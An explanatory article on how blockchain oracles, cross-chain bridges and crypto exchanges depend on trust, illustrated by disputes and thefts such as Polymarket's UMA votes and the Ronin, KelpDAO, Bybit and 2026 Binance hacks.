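In November 2026, another New York judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of wire fraud. Prosecutors had accused the brothers of tricking automated traders on Ethereum out of about $25 million. The scheme exploited the way Ethereum orders transactions and did not involve an oracle, but Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that Clarke expressly relied on the Eisenberg decision. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial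 environment" with no terms of use, according to Protos' *Code is Law*, and did not rule on whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke other laws. If courts continue to reason this way, people who use a system in which nobody makes promises may have less legal protection when somebody exploits it.

### An answer that stands unless someone objects

Software can take the median of several prices, but it is harder to combine several opinions about whether two governments have reached an agreement. Polymarket, a prediction market, sells shares that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so somebody has to decide what happened. It gives many of these decisions to UMA, an "optimistic" oracle that accepts an answer unless someone disputes it. In early 2025 the process worked roughly like this:

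1. Anyone could propose an answer by putting down a deposit.
2. Other people then had about two hours to object, by putting down a deposit of their own. If nobody objected, the answer became final and Polymarket paid the winners.
3. A first objection normally led to a fresh proposal. If someone objected again, the question went to the holders of UMA's token, who voted in proportion to the tokens they had locked up. Each voter first published a commitment, a hash that fixed the vote without revealing it, so that others could not copy it.
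4. After the voters revealed their choices, the majority's answer became final. The losing side of the dispute forfeited its deposit, and voters in the minority lost a little of their stake.

Most questions never reach a vote, which makes the system cheap to run. An undisputed answer is reliable only if somebody who knows the truth is watching and willing to risk a deposit. In a dispute, users have to trust whoever holds most of the voting tokens. The system rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, because it has no independent record of the truth to compare their votes with. This rewards honesty if voters expect each other to be honest, but it also rewards voting for a false answer if they expect a few large holders to push it through. Voters may also have bets on the outcome.

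In March 2025 Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. UMA's voters settled the question as "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. Traders had bought and sold about $7 million of shares, and some accused one large token holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Even if that were true, a quarter of the votes would not have been enough to decide the result alone. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds, saying the market had not failed.

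A larger dispute that July was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before the end of June. He had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. The market had more than $200 million of trading, and UMA's voters decided on "no". They were arguing about what counts as a suit, since nobody doubted the photographs. A more precisely worded question might have settled that, but adding more reporters could not have.

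In August 2025 UMA began allowing only users on an approved list to propose answers to Polymarket's questions. This probably reduces careless answers, but somebody has to choose who is on the list, and token holders still decide disputes.

### What the defences leave open

A lending contract can be protected from sudden price movements by using an average price over time. Suppose an attacker pushes the price from $2,000 to $8,000 for 12 seconds, the usual time between Ethereum blocks. A 30-minute average rises by only 1/150 of the difference, to $2,040. To move the average much further, the attacker must keep the price high for longer, while other traders profit by selling to the attacker.

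But the average is also slow to follow real changes. If the price of ETH really fell from $2,000 to $1,000, the 30-minute average would still be about $1,667 ten minutes later. Someone could then buy a coin for $1,000, borrow $1,250 against it at 75%, and keep the $250 difference by not repaying the loan. A longer average is harder to manipulate but leaves more time for this.

Adding reporters makes it harder to corrupt a majority of them, but it would not have protected Mango, because honest reporters would all have reported the same distorted market price. A limit on how much users could borrow against MNGO would have reduced the loss by making the contract less dependent on the reported price, but people have to choose such a limit and revise it as the market changes.

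Staked deposits are meant to make lying expensive. They work best when the chain holds proof of the offence, as it does when an Ethereum validator signs two conflicting blocks. A false price or match result leaves no such proof, so somebody must decide whether the reporter lied, which requires another report or a vote.

The deposit must also be large enough to make an attack unprofitable. Suppose the tokens used in a vote are worth $60 million. An attacker buys slightly more than half of them for about $30 million, forces through a false answer, and sells them afterwards. If the scandal reduces their price by a fifth, he loses about $6 million, so the attack is profitable if he wins more than that by betting on the false answer. This resembles Budish's objection to mining, because the cost of an attack has to rise with the potential gain. That may be even harder to ensure here, because people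 can place bets elsewhere that depend on the same answer.

Other projects have tried to make reporters care about their reputation. Augur and Witnet represented a reporter's reputation with tokens, but a reporter can sell such tokens or lose them to a thief, so someone else could acquire a good reputation without having reported anything. Truthcoin, conceived in 2014, was supposed to make honest reporting the most profitable strategy, but its design was so complicated that it was still in development in 2025.

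### Whether AI could do the reporting

An AI system could read thousands of news articles, flag suspicious prices and identify sources that are often wrong. *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* accepts that this could make oracles more accurate but argues that it cannot solve the oracle problem. No model, however capable, can establish from the supplied data alone that the supplier was honest. AI also adds risks, because models can generate false information, absorb biases from their training data or be misled by inputs designed to deceive them. They may also give different answers to the same question, which is a problem when every node must reach the same result.

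The article is a position paper with no new measurements, and the literature it cites dates from when few pilot projects existed. But its central argument does not depend on how good the models are, and it is a convincing reply to anyone who hopes AI will make oracles trustless. It does not show that AI would be a worse reporter than a person, because people also depend on sources they cannot fully check. An AI system might well have noticed that Ukraine had not signed a minerals deal, but Polymarket's users would still have had to trust whoever chose the model, its instructions and its sources.

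Esposito and colleagues propose a way to reduce the trust placed in whoever runs the model. In their example, a landowner earns carbon credits for keeping a replanted forest alive, and an image classifier compares recent satellite pictures with earlier ones. If the vegetation has shrunk by more than, say, 5%, the claim fails. The classifier's operator attaches a short cryptographic proof that the agreed model produced this result from this picture, and a smart contract can check the proof.

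The proof would still be valid if the model had mistaken a seasonal change for damage. The designers therefore let landowners appeal to a human jury. The jury also receives a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the classifier, with a proof that the map is genuine. The designers concluded from tests with small neural networks that the economics depend heavily on keeping such disputes rare.

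## Bridges and the committees that vouch for other chains

Ethereum's nodes keep only Ethereum's ledger, so a smart contract there cannot look up whether someone made a payment on a different chain, just as it cannot look up a football score. People who want to use their coins on another chain rely on a bridge, a system that releases assets on one chain when it receives a report that matching assets were locked or destroyed on the other.

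### How a coin crosses

The coin itself never leaves its chain. Suppose Ana has 10 ETH on Ethereum and wants to spend them on a second chain with lower fees. A typical bridge works like this:

1. Ana sends her 10 ETH to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks them.
2. The bridge's attestors, who watch both chains, wait until the block with her deposit is unlikely to be reversed. Each then signs a message that gives the amount and her address on the second chain.
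3. The bridge's contract on the second chain checks the signatures against its list of attestors and creates 10 tokens for Ana.
4. When she wants her ETH back, she destroys the tokens. The attestors sign a message confirming this, and the contract on Ethereum releases the 10 ETH.

The tokens are worth 10 ETH only as long as the ETH stays locked. If a thief gets a false message signed in step 4, he receives ETH that other people deposited, and their tokens lose their backing. Neither chain's nodes would detect anything wrong, because enough attestors signed the message and the contract's code pays out when they do.

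### Checking the other chain directly

Some bridges avoid attestors by having the receiving contract work like a light wallet. The contract stores the other chain's block headers and checks the evidence of consensus, which is either proof of work or signatures from validators with two thirds of the stake. A Merkle proof then shows that Ana's deposit is in one of those blocks. To forge a deposit, an attacker would have to control the other chain's miners or validators, or find a flaw in the contract.

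Users of such a bridge still depend on the other chain's majority. When attackers replaced thousands of Ethereum Classic's blocks in August 2020, any deposit in those blocks could have disappeared after a bridge had paid out on another chain. Checking consensus is also expensive, because every signature a contract verifies incurs a fee and each chain's rules need their own checking code. Newer designs reduce the fees by condensing the check into one short cryptographic proof, but the added code could contain mistakes. A committee of attestors is cheaper and can serve almost any pair of chains, which probably explains why so many bridges use one.

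### The odds of a corrupt committee

Suppose a bridge pays out when m of its n attestors sign, and an attacker has a probability p of compromising any one of them. If the compromises are independent, his chance of getting at least m signatures is

P = Σ (from k = m to n) C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attestors out of n. An attacker can also halt the bridge by silencing enough attestors that fewer than m are left, which takes n − m + 1 of them. With p at 5%, an arbitrary figure for illustration, the chances are:

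| Signatures required | Chance of a forged message | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The formula multiplies the probabilities as if each attestor had its own staff, computers and passwords, and on that assumption a committee of nine looks excellent on both counts.

### Ronin: nine keys and one company

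The company Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain for its online game, Axie Infinity. In 2022, Ronin's bridge required signatures from five of its nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, Sky Mavis ran four of them. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

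An attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems by phishing one employee, the news site ForkLog reports. He then took the company's four keys and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 he withdrew 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. Together they were worth more than $600 million. Ronin noticed six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds, Fortune (2022) reported.

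The formula shows how much the shared control raised the risk. Assuming again that each organisation has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker who breaks into Sky Mavis gets four keys and needs only one of the other five. He has about a 23% chance of getting at least one. The overall risk is about 0.05 × 0.23, or 1.1%, which is 340 times the figure for nine independent signers. With the forgotten permission, breaking into Sky Mavis was enough, so the risk was 5%, the same as for a single signer.

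Sky Mavis responded by requiring eight of nine signatures and planning to add validators. An attacker who took over Sky Mavis's four keys would then need four more from other organisations. But all withdrawals could now stop if any two validators went offline, and a higher threshold does not protect the bridge if signers allow each other to sign on their behalf.

### KelpDAO: a true signature on a false message

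Four years later, another bridge's design made its security depend much more on one company. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether, and used the LayerZero protocol to move it between chains. LayerZero lets each application choose which verifiers must confirm a message, and how many. A verifier may consist of several signing servers, but a single company can run all of them. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the protocol.

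That verifier learned about other chains by querying nodes, much as a phone wallet queries a hosted node provider. Some of the nodes belonged to LayerZero and others to an outside provider. In its incident report, LayerZero (2026) describes how the attackers took advantage of this:

1. On 6 March 2026 they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading code that contained malware, and stole the credentials that kept the developer logged in.
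2. From 30 March they used those credentials to explore the company's cloud systems. Between 16 and 18 April they altered the software running on two of its nodes. The altered nodes gave false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
3. On 18 April they flooded the outside provider with traffic. The verifier could no longer reach it and fell back on the two altered nodes.
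4. About an hour later, the verifier signed a message confirming a transfer that had never happened. Kelp's contract on Ethereum accepted the signature and released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike, two security firms that LayerZero hired, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the attacker deposited much of the rsETH with lending platforms and borrowed ether against it, and that the blockchain Arbitrum froze some of the proceeds.

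LayerZero found no sign that anyone had stolen the verifier's keys. The contract had correctly confirmed that the right key signed the message. The verifier was supposed to wait until a transfer was settled on the other chain, but the nodes had falsely reported both the transfer and its settlement. In its first response, the *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), LayerZero maintained that the protocol "functioned exactly as intended". That was accurate, but the protocol was never intended to establish whether a signed message was true.

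The backups failed in the same way as Ronin's keys. One developer's credentials gave access to both altered nodes, which LayerZero described as independent. The nodes ran in separate regions, which would have helped in a power cut but did not protect them from shared credentials. The fallback made matters worse because the verifier kept signing with fewer sources instead of stopping. False replies from a node would not have fooled a bridge that checked the other chain's consensus, because the attackers could not have supplied the evidence of consensus.

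A second required verifier would probably have blocked the theft, because the attackers would have had to deceive both at once. Under the formula, the risk falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the reduction would be smaller if both verifiers used the same node providers or software.

### Who chose a single verifier?

LayerZero blamed Kelp in its first statement, published the day after the theft, saying that Kelp had chosen to rely on a single verifier despite LayerZero's consistent advice against it. Kelp replied on 20 April that this setup was in LayerZero's own documentation and "shipped as the default", according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026).

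On the same day, the data company Dune published a count of about 2,665 LayerZero contracts that had been active in the previous 90 days. ForkLog reports that 47% of them required only one verifier, 45% required two, and about 5% required three or more. Kelp's choice was therefore common, whatever LayerZero had advised. The count gives small contracts the same weight as large ones, so it does not show that 47% of the money was exposed, but Unchained, a crypto news site, reports an estimate of $4.5 billion at risk in contracts with one verifier.

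In May, Kelp published a longer rebuttal. *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* (yyctrader) describes the rebuttal's screenshots of private messages, which Kelp says show a LayerZero employee approving the setup. One message, quoted by Cryptonewz (2026), reads "No problem on using defaults either" and leaves the choice to Kelp's team. That is approval of the defaults, whatever they were at the time, but the message does not mention the number of verifiers.

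According to Unchained, LayerZero answered that Kelp had started with several verifiers and "manually downgraded" to one. In its incident report, LayerZero repeats that Kelp changed the setting from two verifiers to one, but does not say when. Both companies could be partly right, since Kelp may have made the change itself and still had good reason to think LayerZero approved. The security firm OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero recommended at least two independent verifiers in its documentation, but also describes the single verifier as the default.

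Kelp and LayerZero also disagree about how far the attack went. Kelp says that LayerZero's verifier signed two more forged transfers, worth over $100 million, which failed only because Kelp had paused its contracts. LayerZero reported that no other transactions were compromised, but it may be counting only transfers that went through.

On 8 May LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communications and conceded that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. It had not monitored what the verifier was securing. Brownell (2026) called this a significant walkback in *LayerZero apologizes for response to major DeFi hack*, published in the Canadian business publication *The Logic*. LayerZero also pointed out that the theft had affected one application, or 0.14% of the total, but that figure does not measure how many others had the same weakness.

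LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any application that relies on it alone, and it must check with several independent nodes before signing. The company is changing its default settings to require five verifiers where five are available, and at least three otherwise. It also advises developers to run their own verifier and require its signature, which would let them check the other chain themselves.

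An application that keeps the defaults relies on another committee. LayerZero sets the defaults through a multisig, an account that needs signatures from a set number of key holders, and acknowledges that such applications depend completely on this multisig. It planned to raise the requirement from three of five signatures to seven of ten. LayerZero also says in the post that the defaults were meant only for testing, which is hard to reconcile with the message to Kelp.

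Kelp had paid for audits of its code, but they did not cover the number of verifiers. According to the security firm Runtime Verification, no review before launch listed the assumption behind that number as a risk, because it was "just a setting". An auditor could have found every line of the contract correct and still missed the weakness that cost $292 million.

### Verus: the comparison nobody made

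A month after the Kelp theft, an attacker robbed the bridge between Ethereum and Verus, a small blockchain. The bridge relies on a committee of notaries, and the attacker robbed it without deceiving them about what was on the chain. Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026) notes that Verus's website promises "security without the audits".

According to the security firm Halborn, the attacker prepared a transfer on Verus that put in about one cent and contained instructions to pay out $11.58 million on Ethereum. Each part of the transfer was valid in itself, so the notaries signed it. The contract on Ethereum checked their signatures, confirmed that the signed hash matched the transfer, and read the payout instructions. It then paid, because no step compared the payout with the amount put in. Protos reports that another security firm, Blockaid, estimated that the attack cost about $10 and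 that ten lines of code would have prevented it.

Ben's Bitcoin node makes this comparison for every payment when it checks that the outputs do not exceed the inputs. But a transfer between chains has its input on one ledger and its output on another, so neither chain's ordinary rules cover it. The bridge's programmers had to write the rule themselves. More notaries would not have helped, because they would all have signed the same valid-looking transfer.

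Flaws in contracts are a common cause of large bridge thefts. Four of the six thefts that Protos lists from 2022 exploited smart contracts, and the other two were from Ronin and another bridge, Harmony. Such flaws matter for bridges that check consensus proofs, because those bridges replace a committee with more code.

Verus repaired the missing check, but in July 2026 a thief robbed the bridge again, this time inventing the deposit as well. CertiK, which also audits blockchain code, traced the theft to data that the two chains' software read differently. Verus treated it as an ordinary list of hashes, while the Ethereum contract extracted a checkpoint from it, a hash standing for the state of Verus's ledger, which the attacker had chosen. This let him prove to the contract that his invented deposit was part of that ledger. The notaries' signatures were genuine, and the check added after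 the first theft worked as written, according to Rekt's *VerusCoin*. The check compared the payout instructions with a hash in the record of the deposit, and they matched because the attacker had written both.

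## Exchanges, custodians and deceived signers

Most owners of cryptocurrency never use a bridge or hold a private key. They buy coins through an exchange and leave them there, so the exchange also acts as their custodian and holds the keys. Binance, the largest exchange, has 335 million registered users and reported about $162.8 billion of assets in custody for 2025, according to *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026).

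### Why people leave coins with a company

Nobody can replace a lost private key. In 2013 James Howells, a computer engineer in Wales, threw away a hard drive with the key to about 8,000 bitcoin, and it ended up in a landfill. The coins are still on the ledger, but no full node will accept a payment from them without a signature made with that key. By contrast, a customer who forgets her exchange password can prove her identity and get a new one. There is no reliable count of coins lost this way, because on the ledger they look the same as coins whose owners are saving them.

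People also need a way to turn ordinary money into coins. Dollars in a bank account are not on any blockchain, so someone has to accept the bank transfer and send the coins. Two strangers could do this, but one would have to go first and trust the other to follow through. Most people prefer to deal with a company that has an address and a licence.

If Ana buys one bitcoin on an exchange, the exchange normally just changes a number in its own database. Her coin is in a pool with everybody else's, and if she sells it to another customer, the exchange changes two numbers without recording anything on the blockchain. Her balance is a debt the exchange owes her. When Binance suspended withdrawals in October 2026, The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) described its customers' balances as "a claim on Binance rather than coins they control", which was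 equally true before the suspension. Even if Ana runs a full node, she can't use it to check her balance until she withdraws her coins. In the meantime the exchange can lend them out or, where a project gives coin holders a vote, vote with them.

### Mt. Gox and FTX

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. In February 2014 it stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy, reporting that about 750,000 of its customers' bitcoin and 100,000 of its own, worth nearly $500 million in total, had disappeared. It later found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Thieves had been taking coins since 2011, while customers continued to see normal balances. The stolen coins moved on a public ledger, but customers did not know which addresses belonged to Mt. Gox or how much it owed in total. In 2019 a Tokyo court convicted its former chief executive, Mark Karpelès, of falsifying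 the exchange's records and acquitted him of embezzlement. Creditors waited about ten years for the first repayments in bitcoin.

FTX failed in November 2022 without a break-in. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned the trading firm Alameda Research, and FTX's software let Alameda overdraw its account with customers' money. When customers asked for their money back, FTX was about $8 billion short. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His co-founder, Gary Wang, testified at the trial that the insurance fund balance shown on FTX's website was false and that the company's code had generated it using a random number.

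The two exchanges lost the money in very different ways, but customers of both saw correct balances until their withdrawals failed.

### How an exchange proves its reserves

After FTX's collapse, many exchanges began to publish a "proof of reserves", which is meant to show that they hold the coins their customers think they own. Suppose an exchange has four customers: Ana with 4 bitcoin, Ben with 3, Carla with 2 and David with 1. A typical proof works like this:

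1. The exchange lists its addresses and signs a new message with the key to each. Anyone can check the signatures and look up the balances, which add up to 10 bitcoin.
2. It hashes each customer's account number and balance, then combines the hashes in pairs in a Merkle tree, adding up the balances along the way. Ana's and Ben's entries combine into one with a total of 7, and Carla's and David's into one with a total of 3. These combine into a final hash with a total of 10, which the exchange publishes.
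3. Ana receives her own entry, the hash and balance of the entry next to hers, and the hash and total of the other pair. She uses them to recompute the final hash. If the exchange had left her out or recorded her balance as 1, her result would not match.

The exchange holds 10 bitcoin and owes its customers 10, so it reports a reserve ratio of 100%.

The last step works only if customers bother with it. Let c be the chance that any one customer checks, and k the number of customers whose balances the exchange leaves out. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

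1 − (1 − c)^k

When c is 1%, leaving out 100 people gives a 63% chance of discovery, and leaving out 500 gives a 99% chance. That is a good result for little effort by each customer. A dishonest exchange could lower its risk of discovery by leaving out accounts that nobody has opened for years. It could also invent a customer with a balance of −3, which would reduce the total from 10 to 7. Some exchanges rule this out with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Here, it shows that the total included no negative balance.

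None of this helps detect a debt to somebody who is not a customer. Suppose the exchange has lost 3 of its 10 bitcoin in bad trades. It could borrow 3 from a trading firm just before the proof and return them the next day.

| | Bitcoin held | Owed to customers | Owed to the lender | Reserve ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | 7 | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| Day of the proof | 10 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
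| After repayment | 7 | 10 | 0 | 70% |

An exchange that owes 13 bitcoin but has only 10 can borrow the missing 3 for the day of the proof. Every signature is then valid, every customer finds the right balance, and the ratio is correct. At 5% annual interest, the loan costs about 0.0004 bitcoin, or roughly $30 at late October 2026 prices. Unannounced snapshots would force the exchange to borrow for longer, but even a full year would cost it only 0.15 bitcoin, far less than the 3 bitcoin shortfall it is hiding.

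The proof compares the coins an exchange shows with its debts to customers, but the exchange may also have other debts. Leaving aside any other assets, it can pay everyone only if the coins cover both kinds of debt. A customer can discover that her own balance is missing because she knows what it should be. She cannot discover the omission of a loan she doesn't know about, and the lender has no reason to complain. A proof of this kind therefore cannot show that the exchange has disclosed everything. Proofs about AI systems would have the same gap if a developer did not disclose some of its training runs.

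An accountant could narrow the gap by questioning lenders and reading contracts, but customers would then be trusting the accountant. Proof of reserves can still catch a crude fraud. According to John Ray, who ran FTX during its bankruptcy, the exchange held almost none of the bitcoin that its customers believed they owned. FTX would have found it difficult to borrow the missing bitcoin for a day, and even harder to keep the loan secret.

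### Bybit: three signatures and one altered page

Exchanges keep the coins they need for daily withdrawals in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and most of the rest in offline "cold" wallets. Bybit, another large exchange, protected a cold wallet with a multisig that required at least three people to sign. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from that wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

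Bybit's signers used a web page supplied by the company Safe. An investigator at the analytics firm Chainalysis, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, explains that the attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. When Bybit's staff started a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a hot one, the page displayed exactly that transfer. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address.

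Their signing devices received a different transaction. Bybit's wallet allowed an operation called delegatecall, which lets one smart contract run another's code as if it were its own. The signers thought they were approving a transfer, but their signatures let the attackers use delegatecall to replace the code that controlled the wallet. The attackers then emptied it of 401,347 ETH and other tokens, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

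The security firm Cyfrin found three distinct signatures on the transaction. But all the signers were looking at the same altered page, so the extra signatures added little protection, as with Ronin's shared keys. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) classifies the theft as a failure of operational security, because the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in a smart contract.

### Drift: approvals signed in advance

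A signer can also be deceived about who is requesting the signature. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million in April 2026. This figure is the $577 million that TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* gives for the Drift and KelpDAO thefts together, minus KelpDAO's $292 million. The thieves reportedly spent months cultivating members of the council that controlled Drift's contracts and persuaded them to sign approvals in advance. These details are less well documented than the loss, although GRIP, a compliance news service, also describes how the North Korean operations behind the year's largest thefts up to then made unprecedented use of in-person deception.

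Signing in advance means a transaction can take effect some time after it is approved. A council member might approve something that looks harmless at the time, while the attacker collects enough other approvals and waits to use them. The contract can check that the required number of members signed, but not what each had been told.

TRM found that such compromises of people and infrastructure made up about 15% of the incidents in the first half of 2026 and about 76% of the money lost. More than a hundred smaller attacks on smart contracts accounted for much less of the money. The totals depend heavily on two thefts, so the percentages could be quite different in another half-year.

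### Binance: the signing system signs for a thief

The largest theft so far was from Binance's hot wallets on 29 October 2026 (30 October in Asia). Binance puts the loss at about $6.34 billion. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*, the analytics firm TRM puts it at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, and Elliptic, another analytics firm, puts it at $6.43 billion across eleven. Elliptic valued each asset when it moved, which probably explains part of the difference.

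On 3 November Binance published a preliminary report on the cause. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* summarise it:

1. In June an engineer who worked on the company's wallets downloaded a tampered program while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were.
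2. In September they approached another engineer through a job-hunting site. After a video interview with a supposed recruiter, he downloaded a "coding test" onto his work computer, and it installed malware that Binance's security software missed.
3. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of them had permission to deploy new software on Binance's systems.
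4. Nine days later they used this permission to run a script that ordered the withdrawals.

An exchange of this size has too many withdrawals for people to approve each one, so an automatic system checks each request against the company's policies and signs it. An attacker who controls that system doesn't need to steal a key. Binance found no evidence that any key had leaked, but Karpelès, the former head of Mt. Gox, thought the attackers had probably obtained keys for at least two wallets. TRM's reconstruction favours Binance's account, because on most of the chains the coins left in ordinary transfers that the exchange's own system appears to have signed, and no blockchain could have distinguished these from legitimate withdrawals.

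The public ledger did help outsiders see what was happening. Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) reports that several observers described an attack hours before Binance confirmed one. Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, initially guessed the loss was "a bit higher" than $1 billion, while Chainalysis had already estimated $5.9 billion from the movements on the chains.

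Binance's proof of reserves was less informative. The edition dated 28 October, the day before the theft, showed assets of $171 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance gradually reopens withdrawals after the hack*. That figure may well have been accurate, but it did not measure how well Binance guarded the coins. The next edition, dated 31 October, showed reserve ratios of 100.04% for bitcoin and 100.00% for the stablecoin USDT, according to The Block's *Binance*, an analysis generally favourable to the exchange. On that day Binance had replaced only about 90% of the stolen value. The full ratios and the shortfall can both be correct, because each ratio covers one coin and the missing value was in tokens that are harder to buy.

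Binance promised to cover the whole loss from its own money. Its emergency fund held about $1 billion, so most of the money had to come from elsewhere. According to The Block's analysis, Binance needed no outside loan, but IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* notes that the company had not published a full breakdown of the sources. There is no sign that Binance borrowed the money, although the reserve ratios would look the same if it had.

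### How issuers freeze stolen coins

About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets was stopped early, mainly by the issuers of two stablecoins. Tether, which issues USDT, froze nearly $1.57 billion on the first day, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze more than $800 million. By 3 November Circle had frozen more than $1.1 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Binance clients pull $4.7 billion after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026).

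To freeze tokens, the issuer adds an address to a blacklist in the token's smart contract. Only the issuer can edit this list, and the contract blocks any transfer from a listed address, even one with a valid signature. Tether can also destroy the blacklisted tokens and issue new ones to the victim. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* reports that Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion of it this way to victims and law enforcement agencies. Circle's contract has no such function, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by Unchained. Nobody froze the 18,270 stolen bitcoin, which have no issuer, but the security council of the Arbitrum blockchain seized some of the stolen ether that passed through its network.

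Speed matters when freezing stolen coins. Five weeks earlier, thieves had stolen $387.5 million from another exchange, Bitget, and Tether and Circle froze only $318,000 of it, less than a thousandth. The thieves had already swapped nearly everything for coins without an issuer, according to White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*.

The same blacklist can stop an honest person's payment. Vedomosti's *Криптовалюта с выключателем* (2026), a Russian newspaper column whose title means "cryptocurrency with an off switch", describes a lawsuit by the payment company Conduit. Conduit says that Tether froze one of its wallets, which held $2.76 million, for more than a year without a proper explanation. The freeze was linked to a Brazilian investigation of a former client. Conduit maintains that the wallet had nothing to do with the case, that the police never asked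 about it, and that Tether kept earning income from the assets behind the frozen tokens. This is one side's account of a case still in court.

Issuers also use the power differently. When the US Treasury sanctioned the privacy service Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle immediately froze about 75,000 USDC, while Tether said it would wait for an order from law enforcement. Protos' *Crypto censorship tracker shows 3.7B frozen stablecoins and counting* reports that by late 2023 Tether was freezing batches of addresses at the request of US agencies. The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law, now requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens. The government usually needs a judge's permission to seize a bank account, but an issuer may freeze tokens on request. Mondaq's *The Legal Risks And Practical Considerations Of Digital Asset Blacklisting* warns that the holder then has to prove to the agency that the money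 is clean. Its writers represent such holders and so have an interest in stressing the danger, but the difference in procedure they describe is real.

A person who holds USDT in her own wallet needs both her private key and Tether's continuing consent to spend it, and she relies on Tether to hold the dollars. Her one advantage over a bank customer is that the blacklists are public. The tracker that Protos describes could count 3.7 billion frozen tokens from the two issuers on two blockchains, three quarters of them frozen within the previous two years. Nobody could compile a list of frozen bank accounts in the same way. But the blacklists do not show whether an issuer had a good reason to freeze an address.

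### What following the slogan would cost

Defenders of trustless systems say the victims in all these cases failed to follow the slogan "don't trust, verify." Cyfrin quotes the slogan in making this argument about Bybit, and points out that the signers' hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and sign with it, displayed the malicious transaction. Only the signers' computer screens showed the false version.

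This is largely right for Bybit. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes the check the signers should have made. They needed to compute the hash of the transaction they intended to sign, using an independent script on a separate, secure computer, and compare it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. This might take a few minutes, which is little when $1.5 billion is at stake. The check still assumes that the second computer and the script are sound, and Cyfrin concedes that people find the data on a hardware wallet hard to verify. But an attacker would have had to corrupt two systems instead of one.

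Bybit's customers could not have made that check, and Binance's customers could not have inspected its engineers' laptops. For them, following the slogan would have meant holding their own keys. This does remove the danger that ruined customers of Mt. Gox and FTX, because a company cannot lend out or lose coins for which it has no key.

Holding one's own keys also moves the work of security to the owner. In the summer of 2026, thieves took $116 million in bitcoin from people who used Coldcard hardware wallets (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*). These owners had followed the advice to hold their own keys and had bought a specialised device to do it. According to TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026*, anyone who had created a wallet on an affected device had to generate a new seed, the secret from which the wallet derives its keys, and move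 their coins. Few buyers can inspect such a device's code and chips, so most are trusting its manufacturer.

At Christmas 2025, hackers stole about $7 million from users of Trust Wallet, an app in which people hold their own keys. Binance, which owns the app, promised to repay them, according to DL News' *Binance's Trust Wallet to reimburse users following $7m Christmas hack*. Someone who loses a key or pays a swindler from her own wallet usually has no company to repay her.

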